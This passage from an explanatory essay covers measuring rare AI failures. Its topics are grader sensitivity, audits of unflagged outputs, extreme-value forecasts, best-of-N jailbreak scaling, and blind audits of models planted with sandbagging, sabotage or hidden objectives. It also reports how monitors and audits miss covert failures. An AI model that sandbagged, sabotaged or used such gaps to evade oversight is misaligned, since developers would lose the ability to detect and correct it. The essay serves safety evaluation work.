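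How often a grader misses failures also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harms such as violence. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, one grader missed up to 20 violations for every compliant answer it wrongly flagged. Another grader's safety filter often stopped it from judging the violating answers, which removed some of the most relevant cases from the count.

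Simple detectors can do much worse. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) ran a detector that searches responses for set phrases. The detector labelled under 1% of responses unsafe but missed most of the unsafe ones. A developer with only those results could have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

The least favourable results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested four graders on outputs that models produced under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the graders' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Human reviewers labelled only the outputs that a separate, initial grader had flagged, because reading the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The study therefore did not measure the failures that the initial grader missed, although this choice makes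 sense for its main subject, inflated attack success rates. The sample also consists of unusually difficult cases, so the result does not apply to everyday traffic.

A grader's measured sensitivity may not carry over from one model to the next, either. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the calibration outputs differ from the test outputs, if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that condition on exam questions using Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate and the denominator of the correction. One grader had a J of 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's.

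Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any mismatch. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, borrowed calibration data led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In some simulations, correcting with borrowed data produced a larger error than not correcting at all. Fiedler studied whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful, but a developer that calibrates its grader on last year's model and applies the result to this year's makes the same assumption. Checking that assumption requires labeling new outputs from the new model, which is much of the work that borrowing was meant to avoid.

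### Auditing the outputs that nobody flagged

A developer can also look for missed failures directly by having people read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. This method doesn't require an estimate of the grader's sensitivity.

If reviewers read 50,000 of a million unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 50,000, or about 60 harmful outputs in the million. This assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful output they read. If they would recognise only half, the bound is about 120. Lowering the bound to ten would require reading about 260,000 outputs, even with perfect reviewers.

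An audit is much better at detecting a serious mistake about sensitivity. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for how often a negative test result is correct, from which the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful follows:

(1 − s)p / [(1 − s)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

In the worked example, with a sensitivity of 70%, the share is 0.03%, and an audit of 50,000 should find about 15 missed failures. If the sensitivity is instead 20% and the model has 3,525 failures per million, the audit should find about 141. The audit can therefore distinguish these two models even though their flag counts are identical.

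The audit can then replace the assumed sensitivity with an estimate. Suppose that people confirm 700 of the flags as real and find 15 missed failures in the sample of 50,000 unflagged outputs. Scaling up to all unflagged outputs gives about 300 missed failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 170 to 490. The estimated true rate is 0.1%, and the grader's sensitivity on this model's own outputs is between about 59% and 81%.

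Some of the studies in the table amount to small audits of this kind. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, a human annotator reviewed 741 responses that the grader had passed, all from agents without memory, and considered four harmful. In *SARSteer*, the figure was three out of 274. The first study's rate would mean about 5,400 missed failures in a million unflagged outputs, but about a tenth of the responses in its sample were harmful. If failures were far rarer in ordinary use, the same grader would miss correspondingly fewer.

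Reviewers can find more missed failures by concentrating on outputs that the grader almost flagged, or on risky kinds of task. They then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They also still need to sample some outputs that the grader confidently passed, because a grader that doesn't detect a type of failure may give it the same low score as a harmless output.

### Comparing two detectors

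Capture-recapture, a method for estimating animal populations, offers another estimate of what was missed. Suppose detector A finds 60 failures, detector B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. A has found 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If A does equally well on the failures that B missed, A's 60 failures are 60% of the total, so there are 100. The two detectors have found 80 different failures, which leaves 20 that both missed. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

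N = (n_A × n_B) / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's account of working with AI tools, mentions its earlier use in software inspection. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the calculation needs separate counts of the defects found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both. Both detectors therefore have to examine the same outputs, even those that one has already flagged. People also have to confirm the flags, because false alarms from only one detector would inflate the estimate.

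The method assumes that the two detectors miss failures independently. Suppose a model produces 100 plain failures and 100 covert ones, and each detector independently catches 80% of the plain ones and 10% of the covert ones. On average, each finds 90 failures, 65 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. Together the detectors have found 115, so the developer concludes that about ten remain. In fact 85 remain, and 81 of them are covert.

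Language-model graders seem to tend to misjudge the same outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured each grader's accuracy on the outputs that all the other graders got wrong. Three of the graders were 51% to 59% accurate overall but only 17% to 30% accurate on these outputs. The errors include false alarms as well as missed failures, so this does not directly measure how often graders miss the same failures. But the result makes it hard to defend the assumption that two detectors miss failures independently, particularly if the second is the same model with a different prompt.

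Using people as the second detector helps only if they notice different things from the first. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents caught everything that employees had reported. Capture-recapture would then give an estimate of zero missed failures, but that estimate is valid only if the monitor and the employees miss failures independently of each other.

A related estimator, due to Chao, addresses how many types of failure remain unseen. If f₁ types have been seen once and f₂ types twice, it estimates that at least f₁² / (2f₂) more exist. With 20 types seen once and ten seen twice, there are probably at least 20 unseen types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the estimator to judge how much of a search space its sampling has not reached, and notes that the estimate tends to be too low. The estimate also covers only types that the same sampling process could eventually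 find.

### Sensitivity to failures that nobody has recognised

All these corrections depend on somebody recognising a failure. A calibration set contains outputs that people labelled harmful, an audit finds only the failures its reviewers can identify, and capture-recapture needs failures that at least one detector has caught. A type of failure that nobody recognises therefore doesn't affect the measured sensitivity. A developer would record 95% sensitivity for a grader that catches 95% of known failures, even if it catches none of the unknown ones.

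This problem can get worse as a developer fixes the failures it finds. Suppose a model has 100 failures, the grader catches 80, and the developer removes those 80. The detected rate falls to zero, but 20 failures remain, and the grader's sensitivity to them is zero. Dividing the new count of zero by the old sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of zero failures.

That outcome requires the grader to miss the same failures every time. If it had missed 20% at random, and the fix had reduced all types of failure equally, its sensitivity would still be 80% and the next test would find about 16 of the 20 that remained. Most real cases probably lie between these two. Take a model with 80 plain failures per million, of which the grader catches 95%, and 20 covert ones, of which it catches 20%. It flags 80 in all. Training then removes nine-tenths of the plain failures and none of the covert ones:

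| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain failures per million | 80 | 8 |
| Covert failures per million | 20 | 20 |
| True rate per million | 100 | 28 |
| Detected rate per million | 80 | 11.6 |
| Sensitivity of the grader | 80% | 41% |
| True rate estimated with the old sensitivity | 100 | 14.5 |

The model has improved a great deal, with its true failure rate down 72%. But the grader's sensitivity has halved, even though the grader hasn't changed, because covert failures have gone from a fifth of the total to more than two-thirds. The estimate is now about half the true rate, and another round of the same training would widen the gap.

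Choosing between candidate models has a similar effect even if nobody trains against the grader. If five versions have the same true failure rate, a developer who releases the one with the fewest flags will tend to pick the version whose failures the grader recognises least well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* documents the reverse case, in which an attack generates up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps those that a grader scores as most harmful. In one comparison, this attack appeared to be the most successful, but it was the least successful after correction for false alarms.

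A grader's sensitivity figure therefore applies to a particular model at a particular stage of training. After each round of fixes, the developer needs to remeasure it on failures from the new version that were found without that grader. Those failures will be fewer and harder to find, so each measurement will take more work and be less precise.

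## Experiments that forecast failures too rare to appear in testing

When a test produces no failures, there is no detected rate to correct, and the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. But a model that refused a thousand dangerous requests may have come much closer to answering some than others. Several research groups have tried to measure how close it came, and to use those measurements to forecast how often it will fail when it receives far more requests.

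### Earlier work on rare outputs and repeated attempts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called the general problem low-probability estimation. They took small language models with one to four layers and picked words or word fragments that each model outputs for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates using more than four billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

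Importance sampling methods draw inputs that make the rare output more likely, then weight the results to correct for this. Activation extrapolation methods fit a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimate the output's probability from the distribution's tail. Both outperformed random sampling, and importance sampling usually did better than extrapolation. However, importance sampling works only if it finds an input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't need such an input.

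*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by Hughes and colleagues, examined attackers who send many slight variations of a harmful request until one works. The share of requests that succeed within N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a N⁻ᵇ

This let them forecast the attack's success from a tenth of the attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar law. It assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, where α depends on how many requests have a chance near zero. If 40% succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70% will succeed within 1,000.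 Forecasts of success at 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

The power law may not hold over longer ranges. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, and attributes a later speed-up that others had reported to the limited size of the datasets. Any finite dataset has a hardest request. Once attackers make enough attempts to have a good chance of succeeding even on that request, the share of requests that still resist falls faster than any power law.

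### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

These attack studies increase the number of attempts on a fixed set of requests. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead forecast what happens as a model receives more new queries. They start with each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 9,999 times in 10,000 and comply once. The elicitation probability is then 1 in 10,000, and a single test of the query would almost certainly look safe. If the unwanted behaviour is writing one particular sentence, the researchers can calculate the elicitation probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

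They convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a trend in the scores can never produce a probability above 1. Next, they rank the queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000 of all queries, the second highest the top 2 in 1,000, and so on. They plot the logarithm of these shares against the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

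log S = aψ + b

Here S is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

This is the Gumbel-tail method. In the invented example below, the first two rows are within the range of a 1,000-query test, and the others extend the line beyond that range.

| Share of queries at or above this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
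|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, it would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing any failure. But the worst of a million queries should produce a failure about one time in five.

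The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three forms as the number of draws grows. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−ε), with ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β) for constants μ and β. When x is large, ε is tiny and the probability is close to ε, so its logarithm is close to −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. Each equal increase in score therefore makes queries rarer by the same factor, which in the table is ten for every half point.

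The theory doesn't guarantee that a given model's scores follow the Gumbel shape, or that ten scores from a small test already lie on the straight part. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this shape partly by analogy, offered as intuition, with how regularly a model's training loss falls as computing power increases. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the line bends even for the normal distribution. The forecast is too high if high scores become rarer faster than the line implies, and too low if they do so more slowly.

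Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is about 6.6% for 100,000 queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. For a level of 50%, the example gives about one query in 54 million.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries in the example, it averages about 46%.

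Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that two Claude models and their base versions would reply with a specific harmful sentence. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the measured values.

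A second set of experiments tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere when given two options. These experiments varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a particular job. As a baseline, both sets used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

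| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For dangerous information, the Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when it used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. This is a substantial advantage because underestimates are the dangerous errors here.

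An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such an error would make little practical difference, but the method sometimes fails badly. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

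The probability of one exact sentence is also a narrow measure of harm, because a model can word the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking them for a keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst test query. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. This experiment is their most realistic, but it extends only to 10,000 queries and needed about a million answers per topic.

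The evidence on misaligned choices is weaker than the small forecasting errors suggest. A model may answer a two-option question differently from how it acts in a long task with tools. The two forecasting methods also performed about equally well when the researchers combined ten questions into one measure.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Sampling a million answers per query takes a lot of compute, but 100 are too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to get by with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the altered model gives harmful answers 30%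 of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.03%. Their method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

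Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst-query risk of unseen queries, and the forecasts were good. But this task was much easier than forecasting for new requests in a deployment set a hundred times the size of the test set. They randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests into a test set and a deployment set, so most deployment queries probably closely resembled a test query. The deployment set was also only a little more than twice as large as the test set.

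*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that reverses the change safety training made to a model, then pushes further in that direction until the failure is common enough to count. It then extrapolates back to estimate the failure rate of the safety-trained model. In one test, the failure was code that compares passwords in a way that can leak information through its timing. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method could estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000. It estimates how often a failure occurs on prompts the developer already has, and it requires a program that can recognise the failure.

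### Why forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, which probably increased the error. On four of five other scores from the same dataset, including response length and a toxicity rating, forecasts from 5,000 prompts were too high on average. A developer therefore can't assume the method errs in the same direction for every behaviour.

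They trace the error to three sources. Random noise in the highest test scores tends to push the forecast up when the scores are plotted in the usual way. Curvature in the line can push it either way. The third source, a rare kind of input that is missing from the test, always pushes it down. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts trying to extract a password from a model were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

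Schwarzer and Niekum tested a change in the query distribution, which Jones and colleagues didn't. They took test prompts only from the mildest group and deployment prompts from the others, and the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. Without a constraint against raising the risk, however, training improved the forecast but raised the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%. A release rule that rewarded predictable failures without also limiting them could encourage training that makes failures easier to forecast but more likely.

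There is little evidence for agents. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to a small program that must avoid traps as it moves through a grid, which they believe is the method's first use outside language-model behaviour. Angell and colleagues leave agents and longer conversations to future work. For an agent that works for hours, even 100 repetitions of each task would be expensive to run.

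### Basing a release threshold on a forecast

A developer could still set its limit on the forecast instead of the observed count. It would choose the exposure for the next stage, estimate elicitation probabilities on a test set and require the forecast failure rate or aggregate risk to stay under the limit. In the worked example, the forecast rate averages about 6 failures per million queries. The model would therefore meet a limit of 50 per million after a test of 1,000 queries, while the rule of three would require about 60,000 queries without a failure. Under the same forecast, the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is above 99%, so the model would not meet a limit meant to prevent even one.

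This method reduces testing by assuming that the line continues, so the limit needs a margin. Even if the developer multiplied every forecast of worst-query risk by ten, about 10% of forecasts would still be too low, assuming that large errors are underestimates as often as errors in general were in the misuse experiments. The developer may also prefer a method that tends to overestimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for Wu and Hilton's problem and found that the ranking depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised. The paper's own, less biased method often did best when both kinds of error counted equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do best when underestimates were penalised more.

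Any such threshold needs test queries that resemble real ones. These can come from past traffic. Williams and colleagues found that a sample of past traffic predicted the rates of disallowed content better than deliberately challenging prompts did in six of nine categories. Past traffic is less useful when people use a new model for new kinds of task.

The grader also has to identify the behaviour correctly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model graded the answers. Repeating a request makes at least one false alarm more likely. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 safe answers to the same request. If a grader never detects a behaviour, the estimated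 elicitation probability is zero for every query, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

The forecast also doesn't account for attackers who adapt, because it treats deployment queries as random draws from the same source as the test queries. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could raise a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who notices which wordings come close can focus on those, and so need only a few hundred attempts to find a query that would appear once in a million random draws.

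The method cannot forecast a failure whose trigger is absent from the test. Researchers have deliberately trained some models to fail almost every time a query contains a certain phrase. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains that phrase. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it, but a deployment of a million queries will include it about ten times. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores will come from ordinary queries, and the line through them could be the same as for a model with no trigger. Measuring the 1,000 elicitation probabilities more precisely would not help, because the two models could respond identically to every test query.

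## Experiments that plant a hidden failure and test whether it is found

Researchers can test whether testers would notice a hidden failure by building a model that has one. One team trains a harmful behaviour into an experimental model, and a second team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, has a limited time to find it. If the second team finds the behaviour in seven out of ten models, its search has an estimated sensitivity of 70% to failures of that kind. Because the first team knows what it planted, it can also count failures that a calibration set would leave out.

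AI researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a gradual progression from artificial cases to realistic ones, with less and less deliberate training of the bad behaviour. An early example is "Sleeper Agents" (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully only when a trigger appeared. The behaviour survived standard safety training, but the study left open whether testers who knew nothing about it would find it.

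### The first blind audits

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Those teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The fourth could only send the model queries, as an outside user would.

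The result suggests that access matters a good deal, but only one team worked without it, and that team might have failed even with it. Three of the four teams found the behaviour, but a developer needs to know what share of behaviours one team would find, and a result for a single behaviour doesn't measure that.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder version. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over "sandbagging", which is when a model performs worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that a model is below a capability threshold. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed and three that were honest. Some of the models, including honest ones, also had odd but harmless habits meant to mislead the auditors.

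In the first phase, the auditing team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how probable the auditors thought it was that each model was a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate, first phase | Auditors' estimate, second phase |
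|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one test of hacking skill | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. After the second phase, they had classified two correctly. Their final estimate was 49% for both Maple and Oak, which counted as correct for Maple and as a miss for Oak under the scoring rules.

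Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from a test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers on that test. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way as a precaution. A developer could then measure a model's ability without deciding whether it had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew if there had been time to train every model on every test, but they caution that artificial sandbagging may be easier to remove than natural sandbagging.

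In an earlier trial with five simpler models, the team preparing the models made little effort to fool the auditors, who still missed one of the two sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from ten models and one auditing team.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from a single base model and gave each model one of 14 behaviours that it would rarely admit to. Some were minor, such as flattering the user, but others could do real damage, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing exploitable flaws into the code that scores other AI systems in training. Testing this many models requires a cheap auditor, so the researchers used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess described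 the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models but did less well overall. One of them, intended to make models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. It often led models to report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

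The average combines very different success rates for different behaviours. With chat access alone, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the right tool raised success from 1 run in 16 to 15 in 16. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool added more than about two percentage points to ordinary chat. A developer that validated its audit only on the easiest group would have overestimated its success rate on the hardest by more than a factor of two.

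The agent sometimes had the evidence but still failed to identify the hidden behaviour. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described exactly this, but mistook it for flattery.

These figures are less precise than the number of runs suggests. The chat-only result comes from 896 runs, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points if the runs were independent. But the 16 runs on each model are likely to give similar results, much as 16 rewordings of one prompt would. If the agent either always or never found a given behaviour, the real sample would be the 14 behaviours, and finding five of them would be compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 13% to 65%. The real uncertainty is somewhere between these two extremes. AuditBench also includes no harmless models, so it can't measure a false positive rate,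 and an agent allowed ten guesses has little reason to leave out a weak one.

### Anthropic's tests of its own audits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested its pre-release audit on planted failures. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They added two benign models and ran the company's standard automated audit, which generates about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results, and classified all five models correctly.

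Without that researcher, the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The test conversations with the other two contained open sabotage and even statements of intent, and the audit almost always flagged those conversations individually. But the two saboteurs' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved fairly often in miscellaneous ways, so a release threshold on the average score could not have separated the saboteurs from the benign models. The researcher caught them by reading the highest-scoring conversations one at a time.

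Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the company's released models. They also found that the saboteurs sometimes damaged unrelated coding projects, which made them easier to catch.

In an earlier experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent working without human help found seven of ten planted behaviours. In one of the three it missed, the model deliberately underperformed on research in a way that looked like ordinary weakness.

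Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reported a less favourable result. Staff used Mythos Preview heavily, and a limited set of customers could try it. The company had trained another model to introduce bugs and flaws into code, but only in circumstances that did not arise in its current internal use. The audit did not detect this model, even though Anthropic had not trained it to deny the behaviour or avoid mentioning it. Anthropic considers the circumstances plausible in real use. Its live monitoring did recognise the harmful actions when they occurred, and its training monitors flagged the data used to create the model.

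Anthropic says auditing succeeded in all its previous exercises of this kind, although its footnote on the earlier work includes the experiment that missed three behaviours in ten. It also says that only one major exercise, by Marks and colleagues, involved extensive work to make the planted trait hard to discover.

In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi takes the missed model as confirmation that a misaligned model could pass every evaluation with a fairly simple strategy, if it learned that strategy during training without anyone noticing. He still accepts Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview itself, for now.

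Developers can also plant failures in live traffic. Anthropic inserted five records of simulated attacks into a day of its employees' AI use, and the later stage of its monitoring system flagged four. With only five attacks, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 34%. Sensitivity also depended heavily on who wrote the attack. The monitor caught most attacks written by an AI model, but almost none that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

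### How much a clean assessment should reassure

Assessment reliability is the probability that a whole pre-release assessment, with all its tests and reviewers, would expose a seriously misaligned model if it were given one. It determines how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Let π be the probability, before the assessment, that the model is seriously misaligned, and r the reliability. If the assessment never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

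π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)]

Suppose π is 5%, so 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned. An assessment with 90% reliability catches 45 of them. The other five are among the 955 models that pass, or about 0.5%. With 10% reliability, the assessment catches only five, and 45 of the 995 models that pass are misaligned, or about 4.5%.

| Probability of serious misalignment beforehand | After a clean result, 90% reliability | After a clean result, 50% reliability | After a clean result, 10% reliability |
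|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 18.4% |

False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. With a false positive rate of f, the term (1 − π) becomes (1 − π)(1 − f). In the second phase of the UK contest, the auditors cleared one of the two sandbaggers and only one of the three honest models. If those proportions held generally, a pass would raise the probability that a model was sandbagging from 5% to about 7%. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows why an auditing experiment needs to include harmless models.

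Alexa Pan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in July 2026 that a clean assessment should lower suspicion only as far as the developer has shown that the assessment is reliable. On this view, the developer can't use the 90% column without showing that its assessment catches misaligned models, and planting failures is the most direct way to show this.

### Anthropic's case for its assessment

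Anthropic bases its confidence mostly on other evidence. Its assessment of Mythos Preview found some reckless behaviour but no sign of a coherent hidden goal. The company considers three explanations: the model may have no dangerous tendencies beyond those already found, it may have others and have deliberately hidden them, or it may have others that the assessment didn't bring out often or clearly enough to notice.

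Anthropic thinks deliberate hiding is unlikely because a misaligned model would have had to keep its secret throughout the assessment, and the model is bad at hiding things. In long conversations, an AI investigator could get a secret password out of every recent Claude model. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a secret side task while a monitor watches, Mythos Preview went undetected in about 3.8% of cases where it wrote out long reasoning. That rate is up from almost zero for earlier models but still low. Anthropic concedes that its tests may have been unrealistically hard, since the secret was written in the model's instructions. It also says it can't rule out that the model did badly on purpose, and it claims only moderate confidence.

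For the third explanation, Anthropic relies chiefly on monitored use by its own staff. Because the staff are doing real work, there is no test for the model to recognise, and the work probably includes opportunities for each kind of harm that the company worries about. Anthropic distinguishes between coherent misalignment, in which the model pursues bad aims across most situations, and misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances. It considers coherent misalignment more dangerous but easier to detect, because the model has more occasions to reveal it. The misalignment that Anthropic's audit missed was narrow, and the company regards the miss as consistent with what it claims for the assessment.

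Anthropic also argues from past experience. Its earlier models showed no warning signs of dangerous goals in extensive use, and its researchers' small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The company gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview is further ahead of its predecessor than earlier models were of theirs. It judges the overall risk from the model's misaligned actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

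This seems a reasonable case against a coherent schemer at the model's current level of ability. But much of it is reasoning about why a misaligned model would fail to hide, rather than a record of catching misaligned models. The model that the audit missed didn't need to keep a secret, because the audit never created the circumstances in which it misbehaved. Ordinary internal use wouldn't have exposed it either. The main remaining safeguard against that kind of failure is live monitoring, and Anthropic itself says that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for harm that can't be undone.

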